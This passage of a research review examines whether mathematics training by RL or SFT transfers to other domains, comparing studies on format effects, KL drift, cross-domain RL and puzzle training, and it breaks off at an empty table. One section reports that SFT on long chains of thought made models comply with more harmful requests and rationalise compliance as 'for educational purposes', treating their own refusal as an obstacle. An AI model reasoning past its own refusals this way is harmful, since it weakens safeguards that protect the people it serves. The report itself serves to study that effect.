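Repairing the format is literally a form of transfer, because the model improves at a task it wasn't trained on. But a developer learns little about reasoning from it. A direct control would use RL to teach the base model to state an answer in the required form, right or wrong, and then test it in other subjects. Shao and colleagues did this kind of training by rewarding any boxed answer, but they used it to study gains in mathematics. The 2025 version of the Qwen3-14B study has no such control.

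Answer formatting does not easily explain every gain in that study. On GPQA Diamond, the RL model beat the chat version by 7 points, though the chat version presumably had no trouble stating its answers. The RL model also gained 11 points on LiveCodeBench, where both SFT models' scores fell.

### Five kinds of mathematics training

A fairer comparison starts with models that already answer in the expected form. Zhou and colleagues did this for four of the five kinds of mathematics training they studied: extra pretraining on mathematical text, SFT on a broad mix of mathematics and science, SFT on short solutions, and SFT on long traces. For the fifth kind, RL, they started with base models.

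For the first three kinds, they also trained both the mathematics model and its counterpart on general conversations. The table gives scores on the GSM8K word problems and average scores across their eight general reasoning tests.

| Mathematics training | Starting model | GSM8K (%) | General reasoning (%) | Reasoning tests improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining (DeepSeekMath) | DeepSeek-Coder | 48.8 → 66.7 | 37.2 → 39.3 | 6 of 8 |
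| Extra pretraining (Rho-Math) | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 64.8 | 42.9 → 41.6 | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on mathematics and science | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 63.6 | 42.9 → 42.8 | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on short solutions | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 72.4 | 42.9 → 41.7 | 2 of 8 |
| SFT on short solutions with code | Mistral-7B | 40.7 → 67.9 | 42.9 → 42.4 | 2 of 8 |

Every model became much better at word problems, but almost none of this improvement carried over to other subjects. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pretraining on mathematical text helps general reasoning to some extent, but their evidence is one model that improved by 2 points on average and another that got slightly worse.

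Training on long traces had a very different effect. All of LIMO's training examples were mathematics, as were most of those for s1.1, a later version of s1. Both models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o shorten the s1.1 solutions to about 420 tokens on average, and trained another model on them.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1, shortened solutions |
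|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| LogiQA | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| CRUXEval | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

LIMO's 18-point gain on ZebraLogic puzzles is the best evidence in these studies that mathematics training can improve reasoning outside mathematics, because the training examples were all mathematics and the starting model could already state its answers.

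The shortened solutions help show what LIMO and s1.1 learned, because they answer the same questions as the originals. The model trained on them did worse than its starting model on every test in the table except GPQA Diamond, so training on mathematics was not enough by itself to improve results across subjects. LIMO also learned to reason at length, and did so outside mathematics. Its average response on LogiQA grew from 414 tokens to 2,303, but on HumanEval its responses stayed short, at 228 tokens, and its score hardly changed. The rewriting may also have removed checks and second attempts as well as length, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these mattered most.

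Measurements of the gains differ widely between studies, even for the same model. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMO scored 5 points higher on GPQA Diamond than the model it was trained from, 55.1% against 50.0%. The 2025 version of the Qwen3-14B study tested the same two models and found a gain of 22 points, from 40.4% to 62.3%. Both teams also tested what appears to be the same 7B model from SimpleRL-Zoo. Zhou and colleagues measured a gain of 12 points on GPQA Diamond, while the other team measured a loss of 8.

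### Does more mathematics training hurt other subjects?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues chose most of their starting models for their ability to follow basic instructions. On average, RL raised the 18 published models' scores by 2.9 points in the subjects they were trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points in other subjects. These averages combine very different models, including some with obvious format problems, so the researchers also ran their own experiments.

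Training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model with GRPO on 40,000 mathematics problems raised its average score in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered its average on everything else by 1.8 points, with each test weighted by the number of responses. But scores on six of the seven programming tests improved, mostly by small amounts, and the score on the legal test barely changed. The largest loss was on a test of financial problems, from 52.0% to 44.7%, and the score on a medical exam fell from 26.1% to 23.3%.

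The researchers then trained the model for longer and tested it every 100 steps. After 100 steps, it had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 in other subjects. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 points and lost 1.5. A gradual trend like this is more convincing than a single small difference, and it suggests that further specialisation in mathematics slightly lowers performance in other subjects.

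However, the same tables give reason to be cautious about these measurements. After one pass through the data, the model in the first experiment scored 87.1% on MATH-500. In the longer run, with the same kind of training, the model scored only 72.6% after one pass, down from 84.2% before training. The 14.5-point difference between the two runs is much larger than the average loss outside mathematics.

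The same mathematics training had a different effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and by 1.4 points elsewhere. The 1.4-point average combines large changes in opposite directions. The model rose from 20.1% to 53.5% on the medical exam but fell from 56.1% to 39.5% on MBPP. It probably didn't learn that much medicine from mathematics problems. A change in how it stated its answers is a more plausible explanation for the medical gain, even though this model had already learned to follow instructions.

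## Does imitation transfer less well than reinforcement learning?

SFT on another model's solutions often transfers less well than RL, but the gap depends on which model wrote the solutions, how many there are and how long the training lasts. SFT on solutions from an RL-trained model can match RL on tasks outside mathematics. Long training on a strong teacher's chains of thought can also greatly improve a model's performance in science and programming, but it can make the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

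### A card game with a changed rule

The claim that imitation transfers less well than reinforcement learning became well known through the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a vision-language model on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets.

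Chu and colleagues then changed the rules for the test. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model trained on moves such as "north" and "east", and the test used "left" and "right" instead. They also changed the images, for example by switching the colour of the cards. RL improved the scores on the changed versions, while SFT lowered them. Yu and colleagues describe the decline under SFT as continuous.

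If every training example counts a king as 10, a model can reproduce the examples perfectly without using the stated rule. More varied examples may therefore prevent this. According to Yu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on chains of thought with varied prompts could generalise better than RL.

Changing the king's value in a card game leaves the rest of the task the same, whereas a model trained on mathematics and tested on chemistry faces a different kind of question. Ren and colleagues add that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought. The successful RL runs in that study also began with some SFT, because the starting model followed the required format too poorly to learn from RL alone.

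### Why RL might change a model less

The usual explanation is that RL trains a model on responses it wrote itself, so the model can improve without moving far from its old habits. Suppose a base model gets 17 × 24 right in 25% of its attempts. In 20% it splits 24 into 20 and 4, and in 5% it subtracts 3 × 24 from 20 × 24. The drift from these habits is the KL divergence that GRPO's penalty estimates:

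D_KL = Σ_y π_new(y) log(π_new(y)/π_base(y)),

where the sum covers all possible responses y. To keep the example simple, treat each method as a single response.

A model that always answers correctly and keeps the base model's four-to-one proportion between the two methods has a divergence of log(1/0.25) = 1.39. A model that always subtracts has a divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.00. A model that always writes a teacher's solution that the base model would produce once in a thousand attempts has a divergence of 6.9. All three models are equally accurate. RL tends towards the first because it can reinforce only what the model already writes, while SFT pulls the model towards whatever the teacher wrote.

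In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measured the divergence on the new task for language models and a robot-control model. The divergence predicted how much of their earlier abilities the models lost. RL scored about as well as SFT on the new task, with less divergence and less forgetting.

Researchers used a small image network to test why SFT causes more forgetting than RL. The network had to name any even digit for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different sets of labels were correct. When they used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, it forgot even less than with RL. This suggests that SFT causes forgetting mainly through its choice of training data.

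However, a model that forgets nothing can still fail to improve in other subjects. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL start from instruction-tuned models and mainly measure what those models retain, so they provide little evidence about what the models have newly learned to do.

### Five skills instead of one score

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared SFT and RL on five skills: calculating, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling a fact, and finding an error in a solution. They collected questions that each mainly test one skill. They tested the Qwen3-14B models from Huan and colleagues' controlled comparison of the two methods on mathematics, and trained smaller versions with the same recipe.

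The RL models performed fairly evenly across the five skills, while the SFT models were strong in some and weak in others. On mathematics questions, the 4B SFT model scored about three times as high as its base model at finding errors, but lower at listing cases and simulating. The 14B SFT model scored below its base model in calculation, simulation and especially recall. SFT on long chains of thought led to more even performance than SFT on short solutions.

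The large gain in finding errors may partly reflect writing style. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly and explicitly checked itself, and models trained on long chains of thought have learned to write "wait" and "let's recheck". The 14B results also come from the same trained models as the earlier study, so they add detail to its finding but don't independently confirm it.

Bai and colleagues also compared the parameters before and after training. They report that about 98% changed in every version, and that the total size of the change was almost the same for RL as for SFT. If so, RL keeps a model's responses close to the original without keeping its parameters any closer. But these figures need checking, because the SFT runs used fifty times the learning rate of the RL run, which would normally produce larger changes. The published count of changed parameters, 1.44 billion,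 is also about a tenth of the model, not 98%.

### Eight responses against one

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave RL an unfair advantage. In their experiments, RL used eight responses to each question, whereas SFT normally uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO project and averaged its scores on twelve tests outside mathematics, including science, planning, healthcare, Chinese exam questions and everyday physical reasoning.

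| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Responses used | Average outside mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on 70% RL-trained, 30% Qwen3-14B | one per question | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's responses | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
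| SFT on 90% RL-trained, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

The "RL-trained model" here is Qwen2.5-7B after RL. With one solution per question, SFT on this model's solutions produced about half of RL's gain, while SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B produced almost none. All of these models scored similarly in mathematics, so testing only mathematics would have missed the difference.

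Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of data. SFT on 39,623 correct responses, as many as the model had found during RL, came close to RL. Adding 98,641 wrong responses, which brought the total to the number used in RL, let SFT match RL. As with s1, whose training set also included many wrong solutions, the model learned despite the errors. Two Qwen models graded samples of the wrong responses and judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones did not help, and the average was 43.4%.

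The extra responses also contain more ways of solving a problem. Hou and colleagues had a model label the methods in each response, such as parity arguments or substitution, and found 138 in all. One response per question covered 101 of them, and eight covered 132. They also trained a model on data without the rarer methods. It used those methods in 40 correct responses on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 108 for the model trained on all methods. Methods learned from mathematics problems can evidently reappear in other subjects, though these counts don't show how much the methods add to the average score.

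The best SFT result is safer to read as a tie with RL than as a win. Its lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, which covers only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6% and RL scored 42.5%, and that mixture was 50 to 50 instead of 90 to 10.

The best data also came from a model that RL had already trained, so Hou and colleagues show that SFT can pass on the benefits of an RL run, but not that it can replace that run. DeepSeek similarly fine-tuned R1's base model on responses from an earlier RL stage. With the same number of responses from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT stayed 7 points behind RL, so the number of responses cannot explain the whole gap. The result fits the drift explanation, because an RL-trained copy of a model probably writes more like that model than a different model does.

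Even so, the 7-point gap may understate how well ordinary teachers work. To match the RL data, Hou and colleagues set the share of wrong responses in both large datasets at 71%. Few developers would train on that many wrong responses from a strong teacher. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on the teacher's responses scored less than 3 points below RL.

Answer format probably also accounts for part of the gap, as it did for ACPBench in Huan and colleagues' study. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score at least 10%, and 0.8% on a variant of that test. Without these two tests, the averages are 44.7% for RL, 43.2% for SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions and 41.7% for SFT on Qwen3-14B's. RL's lead shrinks from 5.1 to 1.6 points over SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions, and from 8.9 to 3.0 points over SFT on Qwen3-14B's. RL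 changed scores by a point or less on five of the twelve tests, so its transfer was not broad either.

### Training for longer

Ren and colleagues kept ordinary SFT and varied the conditions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct long solutions by Qwen3-32B, going through the data eight times. The table shows averages over three runs. Scores are percentages, and the last column gives the average response length on GPQA Diamond.

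| Training steps | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After 20 training steps, the model had become much worse at everything outside mathematics. Its responses to science questions averaged 23,300 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so many of them probably never reached an answer. The model had started writing long responses before it learned to finish them. As training continued, its responses became shorter and its scores recovered, then rose well above their starting level.

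Results after one pass would have suggested that SFT on mathematics does little for science and harms instruction following. Huan and colleagues stopped their SFT runs after about one and a half passes, so longer training might have removed some of the losses they found. However, Yu and colleagues cite a study by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which performance on unfamiliar tasks improved and then declined during SFT.

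Repetition itself seems to help. With the number and size of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Hou and colleagues found the opposite with their data: repeating a smaller set of responses worked less well than using a larger set of distinct ones. Both results may hold if a model needs several passes to learn long solutions from another model, but only one to learn responses close to its own style. No experiment here tests that directly.

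The model got worse on most tests, including mathematics, when it was trained with twice as many passes over the training data and a high learning rate that never decreased.

### Better solutions and stronger base models

Ren and colleagues also changed the training examples while keeping eight passes. Three of their four datasets used the same mathematics questions, and the fourth used Countdown, the number game that TinyZero trained on.

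| Training examples | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B's full responses | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the chain of thought | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short solutions written by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, with chains of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions often skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse at programming, science and following instructions. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' low quality. However, Qwen3-32B's text is also likely to be closer to what a Qwen base model would write, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of quality and familiarity. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Chandra and colleagues (2025) that supports the familiarity explanation. In that study, models could learn more from chains of thought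 paraphrased by a language model, even ones containing errors, than from manually written ones.

The chain of thought made the largest difference. Removing it from the same responses lowered the AIME score by 49 points and the GPQA score by 15. Countdown chains, which contain hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, helped more on both tests than full mathematical solutions without a chain of thought. Searching, checking and starting over apparently transfer to other subjects better than finished solutions do.

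A weak base model gets much less from the same examples. After all eight passes, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond, where its responses still averaged about 28,000 tokens. On one problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. However, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so Ren and colleagues overstate the failure when they describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test.

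Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same questions for the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. On AIME 2024, SFT reached 66.0% and the better of two GRPO runs reached 19.7%. This is weak evidence about RL in general, because Huan and colleagues had brought the same base model to 55.7% with GRPO. Ren and colleagues warn against a general ranking, since the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on the design of its reward.

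### Better reasoning, fewer refusals

The same mathematics examples made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% afterwards. When the researchers trained it on the same solutions without the chain of thought, it fully complied with only 23.3%, so the mathematical content was not the main cause of the increase.

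Before training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, then justify answering, for example by saying the information was "for educational purposes". A program that searched for such phrases flagged 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to look for a way past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. They report this test only for SFT models, so it does not show whether RL on mathematics would have been safer.

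### A narrower claim

The evidence supports a narrower claim, which is mainly about the training text. A model tends to keep more of its other abilities when it trains on responses close to those it would write itself. RL supplies such responses automatically, and SFT can use them too. Training on solutions by a different author puts those abilities at greater risk, and longer training does not always remove that risk. After eight passes over the same mathematics examples, Granite-4.1-8B-Base rose from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA Diamond but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval.

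SFT does more than memorise. Qwen3-14B-Base gained more than 20 points on science questions after SFT on mathematics examples, which it could not have done by recalling their answers. But the best SFT results in these experiments also depended on earlier RL. Hou and colleagues took their best data from a model that had just been through RL, and so had Qwen3-32B, the teacher in Ren and colleagues' main experiments, been trained with RL. SFT can pass on reasoning that transfers, but these experiments do not show that it could have produced that reasoning without earlier RL.

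## Which of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles help one another?

Mathematics scores rise after RL on almost any of these subjects, but logic puzzle scores rise substantially only after training on puzzles. Code scores are harder to predict, because the same mathematics training can raise one programming score and lower another. Some of these effects again come from answer format. The clearest evidence of transfer comes from models that improved at mathematics after training only on puzzles.

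### One domain at a time

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, code or puzzles. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did the same with Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 questions from each of four domains. Both teams used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who.

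All scores are percentages. "Code" is the average of HumanEval and MBPP, and a dash marks a test that the team did not run.

| Model | Trained on | MATH-500 | Code | GPQA | Knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nothing further | 56.4 | 67.5 | – | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.0 | 64.2 | – | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 50.8 | 74.0 | – | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knights and knaves, grid puzzles | 67.6 | 71.4 | – | 89.3 |
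| Qwen3-4B-Base | Nothing further | about 40 | – | about 10 | about 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 66.3 | – | 19.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Science | 62.6 | – | 36.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Knights and knaves | 60.6 | – | 21.5 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36 other kinds of puzzle | 58.4 | – | 29.2 | 32.9 |

The best score on each test came from training on that test's own domain. The difference was largest for knights and knaves puzzles, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 97.7% after training on them and at most 33% after any other training. Training on 36 other kinds of puzzle hardly improved its knights and knaves score.

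On MATH-500, by contrast, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 18 to 24 points from training on domains other than mathematics, compared with 26 points from training on mathematics. Shao and colleagues had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21 points with random rewards, so a gain of this size in a Qwen model does not show that it learned any mathematics from science or logic.

The GPQA scores are even harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 10%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing. Training on mathematics or on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised its score, but not to the guessing rate. The model probably gave more answers in a form the grader could read, rather than getting better at science.

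In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on code raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.3% to 31.2% on ZebraLogic. This gain lifts the average of their two puzzle tests, so code appears to help with puzzles. But the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 31.5% before the same training and 32.1% after it, so the base model most likely learned how to present a solution rather than how to solve more puzzles.

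Even the prompt template can decide the result. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles with a template copied from R1-Zero. The trained model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with that template and 1.8% with Qwen's own.

The effect of mathematics training on code depends on the training problems and the coding test. Training on competition-style problems from DeepScaleR's collection raised Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its MBPP score from 64.8% to 39.2%. Training on the Countdown number game lowered its HumanEval score to 23.8%. As with OREAL-32B, such different results on two similar tests probably reflect answer format more than programming ability.

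### Why the studies disagree

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took more care to separate skill from format. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable questions in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output or input) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from one domain at a time, and continued each run until accuracy levelled off, so that the model would have finished learning the answer format.

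Mathematics, code and science still improved with training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables mostly needed training on their own data to improve. The pattern was similar at both model sizes, though training in other domains also helped the 32B model modestly on tables. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science well, so RL in any domain could bring out those skills. Yang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own results. This remains a hypothesis because Qwen's pretraining data is unpublished, and neither team could measure how much of it came from each domain.

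Difficulty is another possible explanation, partly separate from exposure during pretraining. In the Guru experiments, training in other domains helped with easier tests such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, much less with AIME and LiveCodeBench, and hardly at all with ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. Pretraining exposure alone would not explain why MATH-500 gained more than AIME, since both consist of competition mathematics.

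The difficulty of the training questions also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either their full set of mathematics problems or only the harder ones. The harder set gave a higher AIME 2024 score (21.7% instead of 15.8%) but a lower HumanEval score (73.1% instead of 82.3%). LiveCodeBench scores hardly differed. Two studies that both train on mathematics can therefore get opposite results for code if their problems differ in difficulty.

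If the reward is too hard to earn, training on an otherwise helpful domain can lower scores in another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which initially scored 56.4% on MATH-500, on grid puzzles where it rarely filled in every cell correctly. Its MATH-500 score rose to 69.0% when they gave credit for each correct cell, but training collapsed and the score fell to 41.8% when they rewarded only perfect grids.

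The starting model explains another disagreement, over whether training on code helps with mathematics. Such training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by almost 6 points but raised the instruction-tuned version's by 3. Li and colleagues found that the base model had started to write its answers to non-code questions in inconsistent formats. Instruction tuning seems to protect against this.

### From puzzles to mathematics

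Puzzles are the cleanest test of transfer to mathematics because a team can leave mathematics problems out of the training. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles to train a 7B Qwen2.5 model that could already follow instructions. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave, and because her statement is false, Oliver is a knight.

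RL raised the model's accuracy on such puzzles from 19% to 89%. Its accuracy on puzzles with eight people rose from 1% to 67%, although it had trained on seven at most. Its score rose by 125% on the AIME exams from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on the AMC, an easier competition. These gains are relative, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%.

In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, and its MATH-500 score rose from 69.0% to 73.2%. Training on DeepScaleR's mathematics problems raised it about as much, to 72.6%. But both teams used Qwen2.5 models, so contamination may account for part of the gains.

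Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model instead. They trained it on four pencil puzzles, including Bridges, in which the player connects islands with the number of bridges marked on each. Because the model initially could not solve any of the test puzzles, they used SFT on correct solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning model, then applied RL with GSPO. One version of the RL included a bonus for unusual solutions.

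Their hardest test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. The last two columns show the average number of times per response that a model tried out an assumption or abandoned a line of reasoning on these problems.

| Training so far | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 (%) | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@32 (%) | Assumptions tried | Retreats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
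| None on puzzles | 1.5 | 16 | 9.4 | 34.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SFT | 2.7 | 23 | 27.0 | 73.1 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| SFT, then plain RL | 2.8 | 29 | 29.6 | 75.4 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| SFT, then RL with bonus | 3.2 | 36 | 28.5 | 76.7 | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Training on puzzles alone raised pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard from 16% to 36%. SFT contributed 7 of the 20 points and RL with the bonus contributed 13, whereas RL without the bonus would have contributed 6. On AIME 2025, SFT produced nearly all of the improvement, and RL added 1 to 4 points.

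The SFT result fits Ren and colleagues' finding that training on chains of thought for Countdown improved performance in science and programming. The SFT result is weaker evidence about puzzles themselves, because the teacher had been trained on mathematics and may have passed on habits it learned there. The student had also already learned a good deal of mathematics from pretraining and instruction tuning. Puzzle training most likely taught it to search and check for longer, which let it use this knowledge. Even the best version failed on about 97% of its individual attempts at OlymMATH-Hard.

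### What RL suppressed

The "vocabulary" in the title of Maniparambil and colleagues' paper is a set of reasoning moves, such as planning, computing, checking, trying an assumption and backtracking. The researchers trained a small classifier to label each stretch of a response by its move. In the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, "suppose Zoey is a knight" is an assumption, and dropping it after the contradiction is backtracking.

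After SFT on puzzles, the model began making assumptions and backtracking in its mathematics, which it had almost never done before. Plain RL then cut assumptions by 70% and backtracking by 80%, while computing steps nearly doubled. The longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking grew on average from about three labelled stretches to almost seven.

The likely reason is that the model had become good at the training puzzles. Once its first approach usually works, trying alternatives uses tokens and rarely changes the reward, so RL makes the model try them less often. On an olympiad problem, the first approach is often wrong, and the model has fewer ways to recover. After plain RL, the longest runs of computing and checking were longer in failed responses than in successful ones, which suggests the model often kept pursuing a bad approach.

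The bonus counteracts this by giving more reward to correct solutions that the SFT model would have found surprising. For each response r, the researchers average the surprise of its 100 least expected tokens,

s(r) = (1/100) Σ −log π_SFT(token),

and convert this to a score z(r), the number of standard deviations above or below the other correct responses to the same puzzle, limited to between −2 and 2. The reward of a correct response becomes

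R(r) = R_puzzle(r) + 0.1 z(r),

while a wrong response gets no bonus. In the 17 × 24 example, if three correct responses split 24 into 20 and 4 and one subtracts 3 × 24 from 20 × 24, the subtraction would probably earn more. The bonus can change the reward by at most 0.2, so being right still matters far more than being unusual.

With the bonus, retreats returned to their earlier level and assumptions partly recovered. It is less certain that this caused the higher score. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that plain RL missed, but it missed 9 that plain RL solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. For the bonus version, the researchers also picked the checkpoint with the best mathematics score, which favours it slightly. Only three of its 24 correct responses to the 16 problems that plain RL missed contained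 the recovery patterns the researchers looked for.

### Method or topic?

If puzzles help with mathematics because both involve trying assumptions and checking them, a problem's domain may be a poor guide to what transfers. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea within mathematics in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*.

Two problems can share a method but not a topic. For example, you must pick eight whole numbers to be sure that two of them leave the same remainder when divided by 7, because there are seven possible remainders. You must place five points in a square with sides of length 2 to be sure that two are at most √2 apart. If you divide the square into four smaller squares with sides of length 1, two of the five points must be in the same small square. Four points are not enough, because they could be at the corners of the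 large square. The first problem is number theory and the second is geometry, but both solutions use the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more items than boxes, some box holds at least two. Counting the numbers up to 100 that are *not* multiples of 7 is also number theory, but the easy method is to count the complement (the 14 multiples) and subtract.

One of the team's two experiments crossed these topics and methods, with 200 problems in each of the four combinations. To test a model on number theory problems solved with the pigeonhole principle, for example, they fine-tuned one copy on geometry problems solved with that principle and another on number theory problems solved with complements. They tested every combination this way, so each training set served once as the match by method and once as the match by topic. A training set that was better overall therefore could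 not bias the average toward either kind of match. The other experiment crossed probability and combinatorics with two different methods, using 500 problems per combination.

Training on problems that matched the test problems' method gave higher accuracy than training on problems that matched their topic in all 40 comparisons, across five base models from different families. The average advantage was 10.8 points in the larger experiment and 14.3 in the smaller one. Matching the topic sometimes reduced accuracy. In the larger experiment, it lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy by 6.3 points on average, while matching the method raised it by 9.9. Similar wording cannot explain the result, because the same-topic problems were worded more like the test problems.

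The advantage was very uneven, though. In the smaller experiment, it averaged about 25 points when the test required the pigeonhole principle and only about 4 when it required complements. Pigeonhole answers often follow a simple recipe (the number of boxes plus one, as in both examples above), so the models may have learned the recipe as much as the reasoning. Goudarzi and colleagues used SFT on worked solutions written by a language model, so their result may not carry over to RL.

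### Mixing domains and choosing an order

A developer who wants a model to be good at logic puzzles should include them in the training data, since no other domain can replace them. It is harder to determine how the added puzzles affect the model's performance in other domains. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of their three domains.

| Training data | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves |
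|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test's own domain | 72.0 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 69.6 | 82.3 | 67.8 | 24.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 72.8 | 25.0 | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| Puzzles and code | 60.6 | 84.2 | 65.6 | 75.0 |
| All three | 73.6 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 68.1 |

Adding mathematics to code slightly improved both programming scores, even though mathematics alone had lowered their average. Adding code to puzzle training lowered the knights-and-knaves score by 14 points, and adding mathematics lowered it by 21. These drops may be due more to less practice on puzzles than to conflict between the domains, since puzzles made up only about a fifth of the questions in the full mixture.

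The HumanEval score of 25.0% probably reflects a format failure. The same model exactly matched the base model's score on MBPP, where the prompts included three worked examples, while the HumanEval prompts included none. Adding code to the mixture prevented the collapse, so developers have a reason to include some even if they don't expect it to improve mathematics.

Mixing domains looks better when each contributes the same amount of data. In the Guru experiments, a model trained on 3,000 questions from each of the six domains matched or beat models trained on only one in most tests. Yang and colleagues compared mixing domains with training on them one at a time, and found that the order could matter more than the choice of domains.

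| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
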